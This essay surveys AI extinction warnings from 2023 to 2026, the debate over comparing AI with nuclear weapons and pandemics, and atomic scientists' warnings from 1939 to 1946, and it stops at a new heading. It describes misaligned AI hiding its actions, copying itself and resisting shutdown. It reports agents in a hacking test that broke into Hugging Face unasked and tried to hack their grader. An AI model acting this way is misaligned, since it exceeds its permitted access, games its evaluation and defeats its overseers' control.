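# Extinction warnings from AI leaders and the history of comparing new technologies to nuclear weapons

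## What AI leaders have said about human extinction

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning about artificial intelligence (AI): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. People who build AI have repeated the warning since, often in stronger words. Physicists gave similar warnings about the atomic bomb before anyone had built one, and the organisers of the 2023 statement had that precedent in mind.

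More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio head the list. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The list extends well beyond computer science and includes Bill Gates, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and at least two people from weapons policy: Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Christine Parthemore, who directed a centre on strategic weapons.

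Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he kept the text short to unite experts who disagree about which dangers matter most and what to do about them. He said "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also thought that many researchers worried in private while the field believed there were only a handful of "doomers", and that a public list would correct that belief. But the short text also meant that a researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand and another who puts it at even odds could both sign, and signing committed neither of them to any policy.

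In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks explained the choice of pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The public had ignored pandemics until COVID-19, and he concluded that societies should build institutions before trouble starts. He also wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the bomb existed. He pointed out that countries have since cooperated to lower the risk of nuclear war, so a similar effort on AI need not be hopeless. His comparison is about how societies prepare, and does not depend on AI killing people in the way a bomb or a virus does.

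### How AI could do such harm

Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human being. Catastrophic risk is the chance of global harm short of extinction, such as very many deaths. Speakers often don't distinguish between the two. Insiders use "p(doom)" to mean a personal guess at the probability that AI brings disaster. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

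Scribner describes two broad routes to such an outcome. The easier one to picture is misuse, in which an AI system gives someone the expertise they lack to make a biological or chemical weapon. The system does what its user wants, so the danger comes from the user.

The other route is loss of control. It starts with misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern model by rewarding answers and actions that score well, rather than programming its aims directly, and the model may learn to pursue a high score instead of what the score was meant to measure. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a far more capable one might hide what it was doing, copy itself to other computers and resist attempts to shut it down. Anyone in the way of its aims would be at risk, even though nobody had told it to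 hurt people.

There is already a small example, which Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was harmed, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears a swarm that is about as misaligned but much more capable.

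Many insiders think those abilities are close because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI. If that process speeds up, people may have little time between building systems they can study safely and building a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental work. The extinction warnings are about systems that nobody has built yet, and existing ones are well short of superintelligence. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, for the finding that current AI could not bring about a loss of control.

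### Possible, likely, or a priority

A warning about extinction from AI can contain any of three claims, which news reports often treat as one. The first is that extinction is possible, meaning only that there is some route to it that nobody has closed off. The second is that extinction is likely, meaning that it has a large probability, usually within some number of years. The third is that reducing the risk deserves the priority given to nuclear war, which is advice to governments.

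The advice to make AI extinction risk a priority can be sound even if extinction is improbable. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths (0.01 × 8 billion), not counting anyone not yet born. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will not kill everyone can therefore still want governments to treat the risk as they treat nuclear war. Conversely, someone who thinks extinction is likely but that no policy could change the odds has no reason to make it a priority.

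The signers of the 2023 statement made the priority claim. They took the possibility of extinction for granted and gave no probability. But descriptions of the statement shifted almost immediately to the size of the danger. The Center headlined its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*, wrote of threats to humanity's survival "on par with nuclear warfare and global pandemics". LeCun has since said that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which answers the headline but not the sentence that Altman and the others signed, since that sentence does not compare the odds.

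Estimates of the risk vary widely, and they don't all cover the same outcome. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, calls extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Roman Yampolskiy, another safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Most of the well-known estimates are much lower. Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Hinton at 10 to 20%, and Amodei at 10 to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", which is broader than extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about humans losing control of advanced AI.

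So most of these people expect humanity to survive, though they think the chance of disaster is far too high. It is unclear whether anyone can estimate that chance. Hinton himself told CNN in August 2026 that people who give these numbers are "just making a wild guess".

### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

The extinction statement was the second big public letter of 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had organised an open letter with a far more definite request. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk was among more than a thousand early signers, and by 5 May the count had reached 27,565. The harms they listed ranged from floods of disinformation and lost jobs to more catastrophic dangers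 in the future, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). They warned that grave harm was possible but did not give a probability.

Roose noted that few people at the leading labs signed the March letter. Hinton did not sign either, arguing that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". Amodei wrote in 2026 that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how to align dangerous ones (get them to pursue the aims people intend). Both men signed the extinction sentence in May, agreeing that the risk deserved the attention given to nuclear war but not that AI development should slow down.

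In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The institute's 2023 letter had asked only for a six-month pause. Hinton and Bengio signed the new statement, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not. The statement lists human extinction as one concern among several, including economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties, so it again claims only that extinction is possible.

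In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed a letter asking the US government to develop ways to slow the development of increasingly autonomous AI. In early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he favoured both voluntary slowdowns by the labs and binding rules for all of them.

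Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Taken literally, that means AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, which is a stronger claim than any in the 2023 sentence.

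Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of the race, not fake, and thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such capabilities. His request was modest, or at least vague. He urged other lab researchers to stop putting their heads down and to "call for different conditions". His case does not fit well with some critics' suspicion that employees who talk about doom are advertising the power of their product. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), though he still held shares in OpenAI.

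Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. But he considers the risk from existing models low, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at the company, said, speaking for himself, that developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" and that more senior people worry more (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

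Hubinger's post is among the clearest of these statements because it gives a number and a time limit for literal human extinction. Hubinger does not say what governments should do or how AI ranks against nuclear war as a risk. Marks used the looser category and gave no number, so his post supports the claim that such an outcome is possible, but about how likely it is, the post adds mainly that concern rises with seniority.

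Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later, on Saturday 12 September. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown him what a misaligned swarm could do. By pacing he means slowing the gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps:

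1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
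3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, or the Chinese projects will pull ahead. Within that limit, he thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

The essay makes the most detailed request of any of these warnings, and the danger Amodei puts a date on is one of the less deadly. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to follow as AI grows more powerful. A reader could accept this catastrophic risk as a reason for pacing and still doubt that AI will ever kill everyone.

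Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. US Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the details need working through but "the direction is correct". Musk had already signed the March 2023 letter, although Berkowitz describes him as a newcomer to calls for a slowdown. The change was larger for Altman and Hassabis, because the sentence they signed in 2023 did not call for any action by their own companies and the plan they now backed did. Neither man gave a probability of extinction in these posts.

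## Three views of the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics

The heads of rival AI companies now agree that AI is dangerous enough that its development should be paced. There is a separate dispute over whether nuclear war and pandemics are the right dangers to compare it with. Supporters of the comparison say it gets the stakes right. Some critics say AI is too unlike a bomb for nuclear history to be much of a guide, and others say the warnings mostly help the companies that issue them. One person could hold all three views, believing that AI might kill everyone, that the bomb is a misleading guide to how that would happen, and that Anthropic should not get to draft the rules.

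### The comparison gets the stakes right

The argument for the comparison runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could do harm that reaches the whole world and that nobody can undo.
2. The people giving the warning include those who build the technology and know it best.
3. Governments have organised against dangers of this size before, with some success.
4. So governments should treat extinction risk from AI as they treat nuclear war and pandemics, as something to plan for together and in advance.

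The argument depends mostly on its first premise. People usually make a technology safe by fixing whatever caused its accidents, as they did with cars and aircraft. That works only if people survive the accidents, so if the first serious failure could kill everyone, the rules and institutions have to exist before it happens. This reasoning applies to both warheads and AI systems if each could cause such a failure, even if they have nothing else in common.

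Commentators often compare AI to less alarming precedents, such as electricity or the Industrial Revolution, which disrupted many lives but left later generations far richer. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons instead. Both pose risks to whole systems and require countries to coordinate, and the early years of both involved brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions.

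The Center for AI Safety lists professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology among its signatories. Their names matter because they understand the dangers to which AI is being compared, which most computer scientists don't. The executives' names matter because companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell, so a statement that hurts the speaker deserves some extra trust. In September 2026 Amodei even accused his own industry of dishonesty, saying in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks.

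The third premise, the hopeful one, was part of Hendrycks's case in 2023. Coxon also told Fox News the day after he resigned that there was "no other choice but to cooperate internationally", because an AI arms race would be disastrous in a way that no earlier human activity has been. The Daily Wire quotes the interview in an article that dismisses the alarm as hysteria.

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks the large differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter less to the comparison than they seem to. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. They cover the first years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. In these works, she found three uses of the nuclear analogy that don't require AI to closely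 resemble nuclear weapons.

The comparison lets AI researchers borrow concepts from Cold War theories of deterrence and arms races, even where the facts differ. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower will attack because the other could still destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a state holds back from racing to superintelligence because it expects its rivals to attack its AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of arms races with a model of races to innovate. They found that investing in safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

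The failures in nuclear history also hold lessons for AI. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it freezes one country's lead. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies extinction risk, argues that because Soviet spies got secrets even from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, a leading AI project can't count on secrecy to give it a quiet period for last-minute safety work. Differences between the technologies can also be instructive, because they can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

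Finally, the nuclear analogy widens people's sense of what governments might do. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy, and a 1946 US government report proposed that nations hand their most dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Hatz argues that these precedents make it legitimate to discuss equally bold ideas for AI, such as an international monopoly over computing resources.

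All this supports using nuclear history to think about AI. It does not show that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, because an analogy cannot measure danger. Hatz also left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations, so her sample leans toward people who already found the comparison worthwhile. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she reviews, point out that the nuclear age happened only once, which makes it hard to separate its general lessons from chance events. A precedent can also make a proposal respectable without showing that it would work, since the precedent itself may have failed, as the Baruch Plan did.

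### AI is the wrong kind of thing to compare with a bomb

The critics in this camp argue that comparing AI to nuclear weapons gives people the wrong expectations, though few of them deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. A comparison helps people apply what they know about a familiar thing to an unfamiliar one. People know that nuclear weapons are rare, that governments own them and that a single explosion shows what they do. None of that is true of AI, so people who think of AI as a bomb will watch for the wrong harm and choose the wrong remedy.

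Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, list ten likenesses between the two technologies and ten differences. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz add some of their own in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The main ones are these:

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Likenesses** | | |
| Worst case | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
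| Good and bad uses | Energy and bombs | Drug discovery and neurotoxins, for example |
| Great-power rivalry | United States and Soviet Union | United States and China |
| Physical inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips (though Kahn and Horowitz doubt the likeness) |
| **Differences** | | |
| Range of uses | Narrow | The whole economy |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly private firms, which made 51 notable models in 2023 against governments' two |
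| Line between peaceful and dangerous use | Fairly sharp: power stations don't need bomb-grade uranium | None: the same model can do both |
| How it spreads | Movements of reactors, fuel and scientists, which spies can notice | Copying of files |
| Value to a state | All or nothing | Rises by degrees |
| Experience of the harm | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No mass deaths so far |

Supporters and critics agree on most of this list. Hatz names many of the same differences. The dispute is over which of them matter.

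Kahn and Horowitz first point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so governments can restrict nuclear technology tightly without giving up much. Restricting AI as tightly would mean giving up far more. Kahn and Horowitz grant that AI might help a country build weapons of mass destruction, but they reply that having more physics PhDs also helps, and "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

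That argument is stronger against restricting AI in general than against restricting frontier AI, because a limit on the few most capable models would leave nearly all of today's uses unaffected. Kahn and Horowitz reply that freely available models follow closely behind the best ones, and that if the free models are good enough for most criminal and military purposes, controlling a handful of leading companies would achieve little.

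The two pairs of critics disagree about chips. Klyman and Piliero call them a fortunate similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, because nobody can train an advanced model without them, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Kahn and Horowitz say that AI has no real counterpart to plutonium. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. But everyone agrees that once a company openly releases a trained model, which is a file, other people can copy it and cheaply strip out its safeguards, and no one can recall it.

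Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI and nuclear weapons differ in strategic value. A state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even one old bomb changes how other states treat it. They see AI as more like engines or aircraft carriers, where better ones bring more advantage. They allow that superintelligence might be different and could give its first owner a lasting lead, but they set this aside because superintelligence is "an ambiguous and unproven concept". Most of the extinction warnings are about superintelligence, so the difference between AI and nuclear weapons may disappear in the case that worries the signatories.

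In *Today's AI Threat*, a February 2024 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack object to the picture of sudden destruction and propose nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and lower temperatures, causing harvests to fail and people to starve even in countries that no bomb hit. The harm spreads through interdependent systems and is hard to predict. They see AI working in a similar way, with disinformation, polarising social media and fake images wearing down trust and democratic life. They also fear that treating AI as a bomb will bring back the "all-or-nothing thinking" that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

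Their comparison with nuclear winter keeps the scale of the nuclear comparison and changes only the mechanism. A nuclear winter could kill more people than the explosions, so accepting the comparison is no reason to worry less. It does change what to watch for, because a government expecting an explosion might see a slow breakdown as a set of unrelated problems.

AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. After August 1945, anyone who doubted the physicists could look at photographs of the destruction. Klyman and Piliero note that nuclear governance was a response to the two bombings, and they can only hope that policymakers will act on AI without a similar catastrophe. Even before 1945, a physicist could explain what a bomb would do, but Coxon has trouble doing the same for AI. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote in September, according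 to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Supporters of the comparison can fairly answer that a warning is only useful before the disaster, but it is harder to get governments to agree that a danger exists when it hasn't been demonstrated.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) worries about how the nuclear analogy is affecting American policy. She notes that analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but the bomb seems to have become the dominant comparison, and it has led some officials to think of AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. A few months later Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Hendrycks, unlike the commission, sees nuclear history as a reason to cooperate rather than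 hurry, and the analogy alone isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

Gibbons does think the comparison is right in one respect, which is that a great deal depends on one person's judgement in both cases. The US president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere on Earth, and the head of a frontier AI company decides whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm from a model comes later and less directly, when other people misuse it on a large scale. Many people dislike relying so heavily on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with the present arrangement according to polls, and some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision.

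Most of these objections apply to borrowing nuclear policies, such as the AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency that Altman and Hassabis have proposed. They are weaker against the 2023 extinction statement, which calls for making the risk a priority and does not mention any nuclear policy. Klyman and Piliero put catastrophic risk at the top of their list of similarities between AI and nuclear weapons. Several objections also do not apply to the statement's comparison with pandemics, because a virus also copies itself and can cross borders without being smuggled.

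### The warnings serve the companies that give them

A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that its product is extraordinarily powerful. Skeptics see at least three ways this helps the companies. The warnings advertise the product, attract staff who want to do historic work, and invite regulation that big companies can afford and small ones can't. On this view, if the companies gain in these ways, the public should discount what they say about the danger, or at least refuse to let them write the rules.

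Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade is a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne and also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. In the Associated Press article that ABC News carried, he said the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". He called them "sci-fi" and said the labs find them tempting because they help recruit "certain types of folks".

The point about regulation is the most popular, and David Sacks has pressed it hardest. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. In October 2025 he said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses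 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Regulatory capture means that regulation comes to benefit the companies it should restrain. It can happen without corruption, because the cost of complying often depends little on a company's size. If every developer of a certain kind of model had to pay $10 million a year for safety audits, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. The large company could sincerely support the rule on safety grounds and still gain an advantage over smaller competitors.

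Sacks renewed his criticism after Amodei's pacing essay. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict supply, because doing so raises prices for customers. An agreement to slow down looks similar in law, so it might need the government's permission. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected any system in which the government approves models before release. He prefers product liability, under which a company pays when its product injures someone. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as writing that if the companies insisted on their own framework, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

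Within days Sacks went further. He told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), and he suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). Coxon gave up shares by leaving when he did, which counts against that suggestion.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, gives a more careful version in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei, Karpf writes, "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that each of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic, for instance by requiring rivals to adopt testing it already does, and he expects the company to revise any that hinder it.

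He also doubts that the proposed outside evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. Evaluators with desks at Anthropic would do the same work as its employees. Karpf predicts that if they earned a fifth as much, they would end up applying for jobs there, and if they earned the same, the money would have to come from people with a stake in the company. He thinks the better parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

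Sacks wants less regulation of AI, while Karpf wants the government to make the rules instead of the industry. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but it still supports safety talks and proposes a way to structure them. So people can agree that the warnings are self-serving without thinking that AI is safe.

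Extinction warnings might also help the companies by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. Critics have said this since 2023. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sums up their complaint as being that newspaper coverage of extinction takes space from plagiarism and water use, which are also harms the companies might have to pay for today. The Center for AI Safety tried to preempt the complaint in its 2023 press release, which called it "crucial" to address the harms that people already feel. Experiments can test whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another.

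Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, rejects the claim that AI leaders invented the danger to sell their products. His best evidence comes from people with nothing to sell. In 2024 Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Hinton left Google before he began campaigning. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he can hardly have invented it to sell a product. By 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was worried about an arms race and hoped to get rival labs to cooperate.

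That is a good answer to anyone who says the companies made up the danger, but not to Karpf, who accepts that Amodei means what he says. Sincere people can still propose rules that suit them, and may find those rules especially easy to believe in.

Self-interest does affect how much a warning proves. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that an executive would warn about it 80% of the time if it were serious and 40% of the time if it weren't. (The figures are made up.) On hearing the warning, the reader should raise the 10% to about 18%:

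(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18

Now suppose that warnings are good for business, so the executive would give one 70% of the time even without a serious danger. The same calculation gives about 11%, and the reader has learned almost nothing. Evidence of a commercial motive therefore weakens the argument that the builders must know best, but it doesn't change the size of the danger or affect the testimony of academics and retired scientists. Reassurances should be judged the same way, since Sacks invests in technology companies and LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

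### Where the views part

Much of the quarrel comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer.

Supporters of the comparison and Sacks both need warnings from insiders to influence policy. Otherwise the supporters' warnings are wasted, and Sacks can't be right that fear-mongering leads to regulatory capture. According to Fortune (2026), Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 had little political effect because people then knew AI mostly as an astonishing novelty. Coxon's resignation three years later reached more than 100 million accounts on X and drew responses from senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, but this attention doesn't show that the warning changed policy. The atomic scientists' warnings are a better test because historians know what followed them.

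The accuracy of such warnings also matters. If scientists have usually judged new dangers well, the signatories deserve considerable trust even though they can't describe the disaster in detail. If experts tend to exaggerate the dangers of their own field, Guerrero-Saade's impatience looks more reasonable. Kahn's and Horowitz's arguments depend less on this, because people can be right about the size of a danger and still propose the wrong remedy.

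Their view depends much more on whether nuclear controls would work for AI. Past cooperation on nuclear risk is encouraging only if AI shares the features that made that cooperation possible. Nuclear inspectors could count scarce materials and visit large facilities. The closest parallel in AI is the chip supply, and even scholars who favour international control disagree about how far verification could rely on it.

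The last disagreement is about how the comparison affects the people who hear it. Hendrycks hoped it would get them to prepare early. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack expect it to encourage all-or-nothing thinking, and other critics expect it to draw attention away from present harms. These are predictions about how ordinary people react, and expertise in AI or nuclear weapons doesn't help much in judging who is right.

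## How the atomic scientists' warnings were received, 1939 to 1946

The atomic scientists gave at least six separate warnings between 1939 and 1946, to different audiences and with different requests. One campaign succeeded. In other cases, the right person heard the warning but refused the request, or a government acted on the warning for a purpose the scientists didn't share. People often say that politicians ignored the scientists, which is true of the warnings that never reached anyone with the power to act.

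### Szilard tries to stop publication

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one particle could make an atomic nucleus release two, those two could trigger two more nuclei, then four, and so on, releasing an enormous amount of energy at once. He patented the idea in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

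Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history that draws on private papers and interviews, describes a cool reception. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patent to make money, and they disliked scientific secrecy on principle. Szilard had expected something like this, writing that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

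In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, in which a neutron (one of the particles in a nucleus) splits a uranium nucleus in two. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that his chain reaction would be possible if each split released more than one new neutron. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!"

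Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, with perhaps a 10% chance. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled their colleague Isidor Rabi objecting that if a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying of pneumonia, "I get excited about it". Szilard also recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10% now disagree in much the same way.

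On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was the most likely to get the same results. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". But he called the letter merely a precaution and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and didn't mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French concluded that the Americans had dropped the idea of secrecy, and on 18 March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

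The Columbia group had found the same thing. German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, persuaded Fermi to hold back the group's papers. Fermi still thought secrecy was wrong but accepted the majority's view. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

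Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate with the plan, and the editor of the main American physics journal joined in. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

Joliot replied on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard answered that this work concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron. Joliot considered the matter again and decided to publish. He explained in a letter on 19 April that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

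Weart gives other reasons. Joliot believed in open science. His team feared that rivals would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact when, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community were promoting it. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made a difference.

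On 22 April Joliot's team in Paris published a measurement of how many neutrons each fission releases, and the number was high enough for a chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that a week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and began a project in the war office. Katja Grace, who later led the 2024 survey of AI researchers, studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Joliot's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The publication probably did determine when those programmes began. But Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission, so withholding the measurement might not have delayed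 the programmes much.

Joliot had heard the warning and refused to withhold his results, but Szilard kept asking others. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Szilard also got Louis Turner, an American physicist, to delay a paper on what we now call plutonium. Grace thinks these efforts probably slowed the German project, though it fell far behind for other reasons. The effect is hard to measure. Soviet physicists published an accurate figure for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

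### The Einstein letter

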